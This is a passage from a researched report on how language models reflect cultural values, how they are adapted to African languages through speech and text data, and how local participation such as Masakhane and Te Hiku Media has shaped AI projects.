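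Survey scores also depend on how researchers ask. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, find significant limitations in such tests after examining three assumptions behind them: that the results are stable, that agreement on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for different countries cluster near the middle of the scale, so a model can look close to a country with moderate views without knowing anything about it.

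Some apparent differences in values are really differences about facts. For *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) gave the survey to five older models. When asked how often police or soldiers interfere in people's private lives, GPT-3.5 chose "not at all". Only 23% of Kenyans gave a similar answer, while 37% said such interference happens. A chatbot with the same assumption might send a Kenyan to the police without mentioning the risks, which would be bad advice under any values.

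### Whose local norms?

Matching local opinion more closely doesn't always make a model better. In Zhou and colleagues' survey data, 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of Tajikistanis said that it is never justified for a man to beat his wife. GPT-3.5's answer was also "never". A model closer to Tajik opinion would be worse for Tajik women, many of whom presumably disagree with the majority.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that less Western models are 2 to 4% more likely to give answers that violate human rights. They had three language models judge each answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and regional agreements, including the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. The first column below shows how strongly a model's answers lean towards Western countries, where 0 means no lean.

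| Model | Western lean | Answers that violate the Universal Declaration | Answers that violate the African Charter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 15.2% |

The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. GPT-4 did best, but GPT-3.5 leans more Western than GPT-4 and did about as badly as Qwen. Under the African Charter, BLOOM, the least Western model, did slightly better than GPT-3.5. The judges agreed with a human check 91% of the time, but if about 14% of answers are violations, a judge that never reported a violation would be right about 86% of the time. Copying majority opinion is a real danger, but these five models don't show that it grows steadily as models become less Western.

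Local majorities also leave people out. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) finds that, across 30 European countries, models match the values of richer and better-educated people more closely. Something similar can happen when local engineers adapt a system. Many of Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees described India's AI engineers as mostly men from privileged castes and classes. A face recognition service for police in eight Indian states retrained a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned, so the photographs still didn't represent most Indians. For this reason, Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adapting fairness tests alone can be "window dressing" if the people a system affects have no power over it.

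Governments have their own reasons to define local norms. TikTok's regional rules would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves from a Gulf country but allow the same video from Tunisia, although the woman in the Gulf is as local as the officials who might object. Elswah and colleagues warn that such rules can suppress posts about women's rights, LGBTQ+ people and politics. Companies with worldwide rules say that uniformity helps them resist governments. This is a reasonable defence, but nobody has shown how well it works.

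In Kenya, the government and the courts disagree about what the country's norms allow. Gichigi (2026) reports in *High Court strikes down State website-blocking powers in Cybercrimes Act* that in July 2026 the High Court struck down a provision that let a state committee order internet providers to block websites without a court's approval. The judge called this power "prior restraint, the most severe form of censorship". A company that followed the committee's orders out of respect for Kenyan norms would have helped violate Kenya's constitution. Zaber and Khene (2025) point out in *Beyond digital rights* that digital democracy in Africa often depends on independent watchdogs rather than on government-sponsored platforms, so a developer who consults only officials may miss it.

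An agreement such as the African Charter offers a partial solution, because African governments adopted it and it protects people from local majorities as well as from foreign companies. It can't settle every question, and Zhou and colleagues' human checkers disagreed about some violations. But it helps to distinguish adaptations that mostly affect a model's manner from those that take something away from a user. The maternity chatbot can suggest bringing the mother-in-law to the next check-up, which may be the most practical advice in that district. It should still tell the woman which symptoms mean she must go to hospital, whatever her mother-in-law thinks.

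## When does local data improve performance?

Local data can teach a model a language or way of speaking that it handles badly, though it can't settle whose norms a chatbot should follow. Local data helps most when the model was weak in the language beforehand and the new data resembles what users will say or write. Data from a related language, or from the users' language in a different setting, usually helps much less.

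### Four ways to adapt a model

The cheapest way to give a model local information is to put it in the prompt, as Penda's clinics in Nairobi did with Kenyan treatment guidelines. Prompting supplies local facts and rules, but it doesn't teach a model a language such as Wolof, and including the guidelines adds to the cost of every request.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Akera, Nafula and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda (*How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, 2025). Continued pre-training gives an existing language model a large amount of new text. Yu, Xu and colleagues did this for 20 African languages (*AfriqueLLM*, 2026). Developers can also train a new model from random parameters, as Lombard, Mawere and colleagues did for South Africa's eleven official written languages (*MzansiText and MzansiLM*,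 2026).

| Method | Example | Data | Computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Penda's clinics | Guidelines and sample cases | No training |
| Fine-tuning | Akera and colleagues | 50 hours of transcribed speech | 4.5 hours on an A100 chip |
| Continued pre-training | Yu and colleagues | 26 billion tokens | Up to 64 H100 chips |
| Training from scratch | Lombard and colleagues | 3.8 billion tokens | 27 hours on four A100 chips |

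The A100 and the faster H100 are Nvidia processors for AI. Training from scratch looks cheap here only because MzansiLM has just 125 million parameters, while Yu and colleagues adapted models with 4 to 14 billion. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, MzansiLM's final training run cost about $216 and the Kinyarwanda run about $9. Neither figure includes salaries, failed attempts, or collecting and cleaning the data. For speech, the data work is probably most of the cost.

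### What the first ten hours of speech buy

Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, trained four speech models on increasing amounts of transcribed speech in 13 languages. The table shows word error rates for one of them, XLS-R. This model was first trained on recordings without transcripts, so it can't transcribe speech until it is also trained on transcribed recordings.

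| Hours of transcribed speech | Lingala | Akan | Luganda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 77.0% | 100% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 55.5% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 23.3% | 39.9% | 60.0% |
| 20 | 22.2% | 34.0% | 54.0% |
| 50 | 19.9% | 29.8% | 49.7% |
| 100 | 18.8% | 28.0% | 42.9% |

In Lingala, going from one hour of recordings to ten removed 54 errors per hundred words, and the next 90 hours removed only about four more. Akan levelled off later, and Luganda was still improving at 100 hours. Swahili seemed to level off, then improved again, with its error rate falling from 24% at 100 hours to 11% at 400. A project therefore can't tell from the first ten hours when improvement will level off. It can check by training one model on half of its recordings and another on all of them. If the second model is hardly better, more of the same kind of recording probably won't help much.

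Part of the difference between languages comes from the recordings. Afrikaans reached an error rate of 3% with 50 hours of recordings, but these were of people reading sentences aloud, and the test used similar readings. The Akan recordings were of conversations.

The first hours of local data help less when a model can already transcribe the language. In Akera and colleagues' Kinyarwanda test, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 44% before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on one hour of data raised it slightly, to 48%. Fifty hours brought it down to 12.5%, 200 hours to 9.8% and all 1,400 hours to 7.1%. The test recordings were clean, with one speaker at a time, so a phone service would probably make more mistakes, whatever the amount of training data.

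Written text can sometimes replace recordings. Nahabwe and colleagues built simple language models that count which words tend to follow which, and used them to help the recogniser choose between words that sound alike. With about nine million words of Luganda text and ten hours of speech, XLS-R's error rate was 40.4%. Without the text, it took 200 hours of speech to reach 40.5%. Collecting the text is surely cheaper than recording and transcribing another 190 hours. But adding text for Bemba raised the error rate from 42% to 59% with 100 hours of speech. The Bemba recordings were conversations, and Nahabwe and colleagues suspect that the written text was too different from them.

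Transcription errors can reduce the benefit of local recordings. Akera and colleagues also trained Whisper on 270 hours of Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, and half of the test clips still had error rates above 26%. They classed the reference transcripts for 39% of the worst clips as noisy or unclear. Not all of these transcripts were wrong, because the category includes very short ones, where a single mistake by the model produces a high error rate. Still, errors in test transcripts make the model look worse than it is, and errors in training transcripts teach it mistakes.

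### The right language and the right kind of speech

The WaxalNet study is a harder test because it used unscripted speech, with 25 to 190 hours of training data per language. Olufemi and colleagues found that Meta's largest Omnilingual model, the best unadapted model covering all 19 languages, had an average word error rate of 52%. A much smaller model averaged 36% after fine-tuning, and the best fine-tuned system reached 31.5%.

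The results behind these averages vary widely by language. In Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language, fine-tuning cut the error rate from 85% to 37%. In Lingala, an older Meta model with no further training had a slightly lower error rate (29.5%) than the best fine-tuned system (30.1%). In Ikposo, spoken in Togo and Ghana, no fine-tuned system got below 69%. A team that tested the available models first would have avoided the expense of fine-tuning for Lingala and known to expect poor results in Ikposo.

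Recordings in other languages were a poor substitute. For each of seven languages, Olufemi and colleagues trained an Omnilingual model on the other 18 and tested it on the one left out. Each time, the model did 6 to 47 points worse than before the training. Meta had included all of these languages in Omnilingual's original training, and the new training apparently erased part of what the model had learned. Giving a larger Omnilingual model ten transcribed examples, without further training, helped, but it still made 19 more errors per hundred words than a model fine-tuned on the language.

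Training one model on all 19 languages together worked much better. It was only about one point worse on average than 19 separate models, and it is far easier to maintain.

Fine-tuning also shifts a model towards one style of speech. After training on unscripted speech, one Omnilingual model's error rate on sentences read aloud rose from 37% to 42%. That is a good trade-off for a helpline, whose callers don't speak from a script, but a test on read sentences would make the adapted model look worse than the original.

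A Ghanaian project funded by UNICEF shows what happens when the only large collection of recordings comes from the wrong setting. Moore, Asare and colleagues (2026) wanted to transcribe young people's questions about puberty, contraception and sexual health. In *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health*, they fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR, a small model from China, on about 90,000 clips of Bible readings in Twi, Dagbani and Ewe, and tested it on recordings about adolescent health. The last column shows older models that Ghanaian developers had fine-tuned for each language, also trained largely on Bible readings.

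| Word error rate on health recordings | Qwen3-ASR before | Qwen3-ASR after | Older local model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twi | 107% | 95% | 62% |
| Dagbani | 99% | 88% | 56% |
| Ewe | 109% | 65% | 64% |

The Ewe transcripts improved enormously, but the Twi and Dagbani ones were still useless. Moore and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the lack of checked health recordings, rather than the choice of model or computing power. Such recordings would probably help, but the study used all of its own for testing, so it doesn't show by how much. The older models did far better in Twi and Dagbani after training on the same kind of data, which suggests that the choice of model matters too. This comparison is rough because the older models were tested on a separate set of 50 clips per language.

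The project also tested a voice app, KasaHealth, with 50 people. Of these, 70% rated its transcripts good or excellent, and 92% of the original testers said they would recommend it. But the app used the Ghanaian developers' existing models, not the newly fine-tuned one, so these ratings aren't evidence that the fine-tuning worked.

### Adding African text to language models

Yu and colleagues started with the open models Llama 3.1 from Meta, Gemma 3 from Google and Qwen 3 from Alibaba. They collected text in 20 African languages and repeated the smaller collections up to five times, so that Afrikaans, with 5.3 billion tokens, wouldn't swamp Oromo, with 93 million. They also included about a billion tokens each of English, French, Portuguese and Arabic to preserve the models' ability in those languages.

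Training the larger Gemma model, which has 12 billion parameters, on ordinary text alone raised its translation score from 52.5 to 65.8, but lowered its maths score from 24.1 to 23.8 and its exam score from 48.2 to 46.7. Adding code, English maths lessons, and GPT-4.1 translations of English web pages and maths problems into African languages raised the maths score to 30.9 and the exam score to 48.5. Replacing the GPT-4.1 translations with sentence pairs from an existing translation collection raised the maths score less. So some of the most useful additions weren't local data. The ordinary chat version of the same model scored 36.5 in maths with no African-language training, well above the adapted model.

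The next table gives average scores for five of the models on the AfroBench-Lite tasks, using the mixture with code, maths and machine translations. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier AfroBench-Lite results because Yu and colleagues covered more languages and scored translation differently. The English and African averages cover slightly different tasks.

| Base model (parameters) | African languages, before | After | English, before | After |
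| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 35.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 40.3 | 47.9 | 59.1 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 54.8 | 58.8 | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion) | 33.5 | 59.1 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 3 (14 billion) | 40.3 | 63.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |

Qwen 3 officially supported very few African languages, yet the adapted Qwen models ended up scoring higher than Gemma models that had started well above them. The largest even beat an unadapted Gemma with 27 billion parameters, which scored 60.7. Yu and colleagues conclude that a base model's general ability matters more than how many languages it already covers. These results fit that conclusion, though three model families are a small sample.

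The data matters as well. Princeton's earlier *Lugha-Llama* project trained a Llama model of the same size on 10 billion tokens. The version trained only on a corpus of African-language text scored 45.9 on these tests, compared with 49.4 for Yu and colleagues' Llama.

As with speech, the gains hardly spread to other languages. The team adapted a newer Qwen model to the same 20 languages and tested it on languages outside that group, including Ewe, Luganda, Twi and Wolof. Its average score on those other languages went from 32.3 to 32.0. When the team added text in 30 more languages, including these, the average rose to 48.6, and performance on the original 20 languages did not drop.

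Some of the improvement comes from general progress in AI models. Before any adaptation, Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 31.5 on the 20 languages, and Qwen 3.5, its successor of the same size, scored 46.0. Adaptation then added 23 points to the older model and 11 to the newer one. The extra training was still worthwhile, but a charity paying for it will probably have to repeat it, or will need less of it, when the next model comes out.

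### Higher benchmark scores, worse tutors

In another study, the adapted models did much worse than the ordinary ones. Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *AFRILANGTUTOR*, tested models as tutors for English speakers who want to learn one of ten African languages. GPT-5.2 marked each answer on whether it followed the request, explained enough, got the language and culture right, and read naturally. The ordinary Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored 59.9, and Yu and colleagues' adapted version scored 32.3. For Llama models with 8 billion parameters, the ordinary version scored 58.5 and the adapted one 33.4. An ordinary Llama with only one billion parameters scored 50.7, higher than both adapted models.

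Belay and colleagues suggest that the extra training on code, maths and African-language text left the models poorly suited to explaining things in English. A lack of instruction tuning (further training on examples of good answers, as chatbots get) seems a simpler and more likely cause. Belay and colleagues describe every model in their test as instruction-tuned, but Yu and colleagues say that their own models were not. A model without instruction tuning tends to continue a text instead of answering it. If a learner asks it to explain the Hausa word for "water", it may produce three more questions of the same kind. This weakness did not show in the AfroBench-Lite tests because Yu and colleagues first gave the models five or eight worked examples of each task.

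If this is right, the models couldn't teach because the project stopped one stage too early, not because the African text made them worse at it. Yu and colleagues mention that good instruction data for African languages is scarce, so adding that stage wouldn't be easy.

Belay and colleagues used bilingual dictionaries as a fairly cheap source of local data. They collected 194,792 entries, had native speakers check them, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn them into nearly 69,000 training examples of tutoring. Fine-tuning on these raised the ordinary Llama's score from 58.5 to 69.9 and the ordinary Gemma's from 59.9 to 65.9. The test questions came from the same dictionaries and another AI model marked the answers, so the study shows that the models gave more suitable answers but not that anyone learned more Hausa.

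### Do small local models beat large general ones?

Local data can improve performance on narrow tasks. Lombard and colleagues fine-tuned MzansiLM on about 5,700 isiXhosa sentences to pick out names of people, places and organisations. It scored 48.4 out of 100, while Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, a model 560 times larger, scored 8.2. But the researchers gave Llama only a few examples in its prompt and did not fine-tune it on the same sentences, so the result is better evidence that training examples help than that a model's origin matters.

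An older type of model did better still. AfriBERTa, built to label African text rather than write it, is almost the same size as MzansiLM and scored 85.0. Another labelling model, AfroXLMR, has 270 million parameters and correctly identified what isiXhosa users wanted 97% of the time, compared with 34% for Llama, while MzansiLM did no better than chance. AfroXLMR's score is also above GPT-4.1's average in African languages on this kind of task, so a helpline that only needs to sort incoming messages could run a small labelling model on a laptop and probably get better results than with a large chatbot.

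MzansiLM can't replace the chatbot. It scored about 28% on reading questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. Its training text also covers South Africa's languages unevenly, with 84% in Afrikaans and English and 0.02% in isiNdebele. Lombard and colleagues tried a more balanced mixture, but the model got worse, presumably because the mixture contained less text overall.

MORENA, which the South African company Vambo AI released in October 2026, is twelve times larger, with 1.5 billion parameters. It covers 12 African languages plus English and French. In allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026), co-founder Isheanesu Misi says that it predicts African text better than a Google model eight times its size. However, the tutoring study suggests that a model can predict text well and still answer questions badly. Misi also calls MORENA the largest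 open African model trained from scratch, though *Aura-2B* has 1.8 billion parameters and covers 37 African languages. Vambo AI recommends fine-tuning MORENA before use.

None of these comparisons includes the best models of late 2026, whose exam scores in Swahili and Yoruba nearly match their English ones. For open-ended questions in those languages, a charity with a reliable internet connection has little reason to choose a small local model on quality alone. The case for a local model is stronger in languages where the large models are still weak, and in places where the connection is unreliable, a monthly bill is hard to pay, or relying on a foreign supplier is a problem.

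### Translating and transcribing without internet

A phone that translates speech offline has to recognise the words, translate them and read out the result using only its own memory and processor. Olufemi and colleagues measured speech recognition on a single thread of an ordinary processor, which is closer to a phone than a data centre is.

| Fine-tuned speech model | Average word error rate | Speed and memory |
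| --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper-Tiny | 44.8% | Faster than real time, from about 1 GB |
| Small Omnilingual | 35.0% | About four times faster than real time, 3.2 GB |
| Omnilingual with a language model attached | 31.5% | Four to five times slower than real time, 10.5 GB |

The most accurate system would take 40 to 50 seconds to transcribe a ten-second message, if the phone had enough memory to run it. Whisper-Tiny fits in memory more easily, but it got stuck repeating the same words in about one clip in eighty. The small Omnilingual model looks like the best compromise. At its error rate, the transcript of a six-word question contains about two mistakes on average, and the translator has to work from that transcript.

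Translation is now feasible with small models. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from NLLB, Meta's family of translation models, scored 61.3. The smaller Gemma model scored 36.0 before adaptation and 63.2 after it, ahead of a 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB model. Compressing the models to about half a byte per parameter would reduce the small NLLB to around 0.7 GB and the Gemma to around 2 GB, with some loss of quality. The scores measure accuracy on written sentences, not speed on a cheap phone or accuracy when the input is a faulty transcript. Offline translation therefore seems good enough for asking directions or the price of seed, but too risky for the dose of a medicine unless someone checks it.

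Running a model locally has other advantages. A teenager's question about contraception can stay on the phone, there is no fee per token, and a foreign company can't switch off or replace a downloaded model overnight. Someone still has to maintain the model, though, and its original developer can keep some control through the licence. Olufemi and colleagues let anyone reuse most of their models, but those based on Meta's MMS carry Meta's ban on commercial use, so a start-up couldn't build a paid service on them.

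### The LINGUA Africa projects

Most African languages still don't have ten hours of good recordings, and a funding scheme called LINGUA Africa aims to provide some. Its backers are Microsoft, the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm and the Masakhane African Languages Hub. The Hub reports more than 800 applications. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists the 26 winners, which cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages. According to iAfrica, a project could apply for up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits.

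Several of the projects address gaps that affected the studies above. A Ghanaian company will build clinical language resources in Twi, Ga and Ewe, similar to those Moore and colleagues lacked. HausaNLP, a Nigerian group, will adapt speech models to the Hausa of Sokoto, Zaria and Katsina as well as the dominant Kano dialect. Makerere University in Uganda will record speech about maternal and child health in five languages, including Dinka and Juba Arabic. Another project collects material from community newsrooms in seven languages, one of them Oshiwambo, the Namibian language group that includes Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama.

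Sorting web text by language is a related problem. GSMA, the phone operators' association, and the French company Pleias have released CommonLingua, a very small open model that identifies 61 languages.

The mix of funding may not match the need. Fine-tuning a speech recogniser can cost less than a good microphone. Moore and colleagues found that transcribing, and especially having native speakers check the transcripts, took much longer than recording. Speech projects therefore probably need cash to pay transcribers and checkers more than they need computing credits, which matter more for continued pre-training. The projects have no results yet. To find out whether the new data helps, each team will need to set aside some recordings of the farmers, patients or pupils it hopes to serve, and test the best existing model on them before training its own.

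## Which forms of participation have helped?

Besides supplying recordings for an AI project, local people can tell developers what they need, help design the system, or own it. Heeks warned in 2002, however, that participative techniques were also imported. Western designers had developed them for Western organisations, and the techniques failed in a Mexican hospital and a South African health project.

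*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces modern participatory methods mainly to Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, where researchers wanted to give workers more control over pay, tasks and new technology. A workshop in that tradition is designed for staff who can contradict a manager without risking their jobs, have time to attend, and can expect someone to act on what they say. A clinic may meet none of these conditions, so a participatory method can have its own design-reality gap.

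Two failures don't show that participatory design can't work in other settings. South African health workers helped to shape the software that became DHIS2. Titlestad, Staring and Braa (2009) argue in *Distributed Development to Enable User Participation* that participatory design still has unused potential in Africa and Asia, though Braa helped to create DHIS2 and so isn't neutral.

### Four levels of participation

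Participation can range from answering a survey to having the power to switch a system off. The last column below gives the comparison that would show whether each level helped.

| Level | What local people do | What they can change | Useful comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consulted | Answer questions or try a prototype | Whatever the developers agree to change | The same tool built without asking anyone |
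| Supplying data | Record, write, translate or label | What the model learns from | The same model without the data, or with data from elsewhere |
| Co-designing | Choose tasks, features and tests with the developers | What the system does | A tool that developers designed alone on the same budget |
| Owning and governing | Set the terms of use, and refuse if they want to | Whether the system exists and who profits from it | A similar tool under outside ownership, followed for years |

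A higher level isn't always better. A farmer may be happy to answer ten questions and have no wish to help govern a database.

### What consultation can catch

Consultation takes few resources, and its clearest benefit is revealing obstacles early. Majumdar's *Why AI Built to Help Gets Shelved* summarises a 2026 study based on interviews with 26 researchers about 38 projects that applied AI to problems such as public health and conservation. In one wildlife project, a senior official loved the idea, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and better guns, not AI. Asking the rangers first would probably have saved a lot of work.

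Trials provide limited evidence on whether consultation helps. Penda improved its tool in response to clinicians' difficulties, but coaching and faster software arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects. The Kenyan AI business adviser seems to have hurt weaker businesses despite months of testing with users, but the trial can't show whether an adviser built without that testing would have been worse.

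The results of participation also depend on who attends. Philippine health managers, for example, sent stand-ins to planning workshops. Developers can ignore what participants say, which is why *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) distinguishes consulting users from sharing power with them.

### Volunteers who supply data

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, started Common Voice in 2017. Volunteers read sentences aloud on a website, other volunteers check the recordings, and Mozilla publishes them for anyone to use, including companies. In Rwanda a local company, Digital Umuganda, organised the volunteers, and by 2021 the Kinyarwanda collection had more than 2,000 hours of recordings, second only to English.

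Researchers can easily measure the value of such data by training the same model with and without it. Local recordings often cut error rates a great deal, though sentences read aloud prepare a model less well for real conversation. These gains don't show the benefit of volunteering itself, because paid readers could have made the same recordings. Volunteering lets speakers start a collection without waiting for a company to decide that their language is profitable.

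People can also supply data without gaining any influence. Birhane and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images that researchers used to train and test image recognition software. More than 49,000 paid workers in 167 countries checked the images, and none of them had a say in what the software would do.

### Masakhane's translation project

Members of the Masakhane network chose the languages, built the models and judged the results, as well as supplying data. *Masakhane* (2020), their first paper, dates the network's founding to the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school. Africans were nearly absent from the field at the time. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) reports that only five of 2,695 affiliations at the five main language-technology conferences in 2018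 were African institutions.

Anyone could join the network, with or without a degree. Members met by video every week, voted on the agenda and published notes for people who missed meetings. Beginners followed tutorials that let them train a translation model on Google's online computers. Within about a year the network had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries.

Some participants brought their own projects. A Nigerian team translated its members' writings, including undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped a programmer obtain parliamentary texts that were public but hard to extract.

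By late 2020, 33 participants had contributed 46 benchmarks, each a trained translation model with its test score. They covered English into 39 African languages, French into two more, and three languages into English. Most of the models learned from JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts, and the standard test sentences came from the same source.

To test the models on other subjects, 11 members corrected 707 translations in nine languages within ten days, some with help from family and friends. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation. In the last column, the reference is the volunteer's corrected version of a translated COVID-19 survey.

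| Language | Sentence pairs for training | Score on the standard test | Score on the COVID-19 survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 |
| Hausa | 333,845 | 41.1 | 27.0 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 |

Correctors start from the machine's wording, so the last column should make the models look better than they are. Even so, they changed almost all of the Dendi and Pidgin translations. Only people who read those languages could have found this out, and it is the study's best evidence that participation helped.

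The volunteers' judgements were rough. The Yoruba volunteer changed very little, perhaps because the translations were good or because the volunteer was lenient. Nekoto and colleagues suggest that Igbo did much worse partly because the model's output mixed dialects, while the volunteer had to settle on one. Only Hausa had two volunteers, and they agreed only moderately.

Nekoto and colleagues had no earlier systems to compare some of their models with, so they judged the project by its participants, languages and publications instead. Many of these languages had no translation system before, so the project clearly widened coverage. The project doesn't show that a company with the same money would have built worse models. The religious text used for training also limited what members could achieve, however much control they had.

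The Masakhane network has outlasted its translation models of 2020, which are now obsolete. *Lanfrica* (2020) describes an early offshoot, a community-run catalogue of research on African languages. People working with Masakhane later wrote the report on which African languages are ready for AI safety tests. The Masakhane African Languages Hub is one of the backers of LINGUA Africa's 26 data projects.

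### Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

Five Māori tribes, or iwi, collectively own Te Hiku Media, a radio station and technology developer in the far north of New Zealand. According to its own account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, it began broadcasting in 1990 and recorded elders and community meetings for decades. In 2013 a meeting of elders and other native speakers approved a move into digital media. Staff later tried to transcribe the archive by hand, found it too slow, and in 2018 won a government grant to teach computers Māori.

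That year the community recorded and labelled 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days, according to Birhane and colleagues. Te Hiku used its recordings to build a transcription tool and a synthetic Māori voice. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) puts the transcription tool's accuracy at 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. If accuracy means the share of words transcribed correctly, the tool gets about one word in 12 wrong in Māori and nearly one in five wrong in mixed speech.

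*Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) cites Time magazine's report that Te Hiku's Māori-language tool beat similar attempts by large technology companies. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told the NZ Herald (2024) that the companies had no proficient Māori speakers working on their tools. Te Hiku also had fluent staff, a large archive and the community's trust, so the comparison can't show how much of its lead came from ownership.

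Ownership probably made it easier to get the data. Te Hiku calls itself a guardian of the recordings rather than their owner. Its licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship, requires any benefit to go back to the people the data came from. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* adds that contributors gave full consent and keep ownership, and that the licence forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance. According to RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, the conditions on archive recordings supplied to Te Hiku included that nobody profit from access to them and that the tools be checked for how well they handle dialects. A commercial company would have struggled to accept these terms.

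The licence makes Te Hiku's data harder to get than Common Voice, which anyone can download and use to train a model the same day. Researchers have to ask Te Hiku for access, and staff decide according to Māori custom. Te Hiku argues that openness mostly benefits people with the money and computers to use open data, and that few Indigenous people have them. It also acknowledges that a community can guard its knowledge so closely that its own members lose access. That would be a serious problem for Te Hiku, because 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the Far North.

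A voice model at the University of Waikato raises the same question about a single speaker. According to the university's *A voice for the future*, the team recorded a well-known local authority on the language reading thousands of sentences, and the result is hard to tell from the real voice. Te Taka Keegan, who led the work, has not released the model publicly and is discussing guardianship with the speaker's three tribes. The caution seems sensible, because anyone with an open copy could make that voice say anything.

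### Unpaid work or a stamp of approval

The best-known criticism of participation in AI comes from Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They point out that people already take part in AI on a huge scale, mostly without knowing it. For example, someone who picks out photographs to prove they aren't a robot is labelling data without pay. They also warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation holds a workshop, changes nothing, and then cites the workshop as proof that the community agreed.

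They also think participation conflicts with how software companies grow. Copying a maternity chatbot to a second district costs almost nothing, but asking the women there what they need costs about as much as it did in the first. A company that wants to expand quickly therefore has a reason to consult once and assume the answers apply everywhere.

Birhane and colleagues give an older example of false participation. In the 1920s, Britain ruled its African colonies partly through local chiefs, which made colonial orders look like local ones. Birhane and colleagues warn that the poorest people, those who can't read, and those with no spare time are the most likely to be missing from any project. They also worry that companies could build products on Masakhane's shared data and keep the profits.

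Paying people answers part of the criticism. Sloane and colleagues ask for consent, a way to opt out, and compensation. Meta commissioned some of the new speech recordings for its Omnilingual system from native speakers, and Karya, an Indian data organisation, says it pays rural workers well above the minimum wage and shares the proceeds when it resells their data. Masakhane's volunteers benefited in other ways. In a survey, 86.5% of respondents said the network had helped them find mentors or collaborators, and more than ten participants went on to publish research. These benefits are valuable to a student but probably much less so to a farmer who records phrases.

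Payment doesn't give people control, though. A worker can earn a good wage for reading sentences that later train a surveillance tool. Te Hiku's licence and Masakhane's votes address this more directly by letting members refuse. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can share power in this way while their business depends on taking data cheaply. Neither Te Hiku nor Masakhane is a company of that kind, so their examples don't show whether such companies could share power.

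### Nobody seems to have tested it directly

A direct test would compare the same system built with and without participation, but recent papers mostly describe participation rather than test it. The five case studies in *Participatory AI* (2025) are "analytical rather than empirical" and are meant to illustrate a framework. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies suggesting that frontline users can improve a system's performance and spot risks that developers miss, but finds that most participatory efforts are still limited in scope.

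In *Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools*, Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino (2026) studied Commons Connect, which helps villagers in rural India plan ponds, wells and dams and request them from the village council. A non-profit based at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi runs it with local charities. Young villagers called landscape stewards gather data with their neighbours and take the plans to the council. Ganapathy and colleagues conclude that such tools work more fairly when designers start from the problem rather than the AI and avoid doing too much with AI. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one project in its pilot stage, with no comparison.

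Birhane and colleagues argue that the benefits of participation, such as confidence and new skills, are gradual and hard to count. But a project can easily list every decision that participants changed, and an empty list would suggest participation-washing.

A funder could run a fuller test by choosing 20 similar districts and randomly assigning ten to let nurses and mothers co-design a maternity chatbot. In the other ten, engineers would design one alone with the same budget. Nurses could then count the emergencies each chatbot missed. Even if thousands of women used the chatbots, the trial would compare only ten designs with ten others, so it could detect only a fairly large difference. This may be one reason nobody has run such a trial.

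### Why useful projects end

Participation can't help for long if the project closes. Majumdar cites a count of more than 600 socially useful AI projects between 2018 and 2023, only 28% of which reached real-world use. Almost all of the 26 researchers in the interview study had a project that never left the laboratory, and they rarely blamed the technology.

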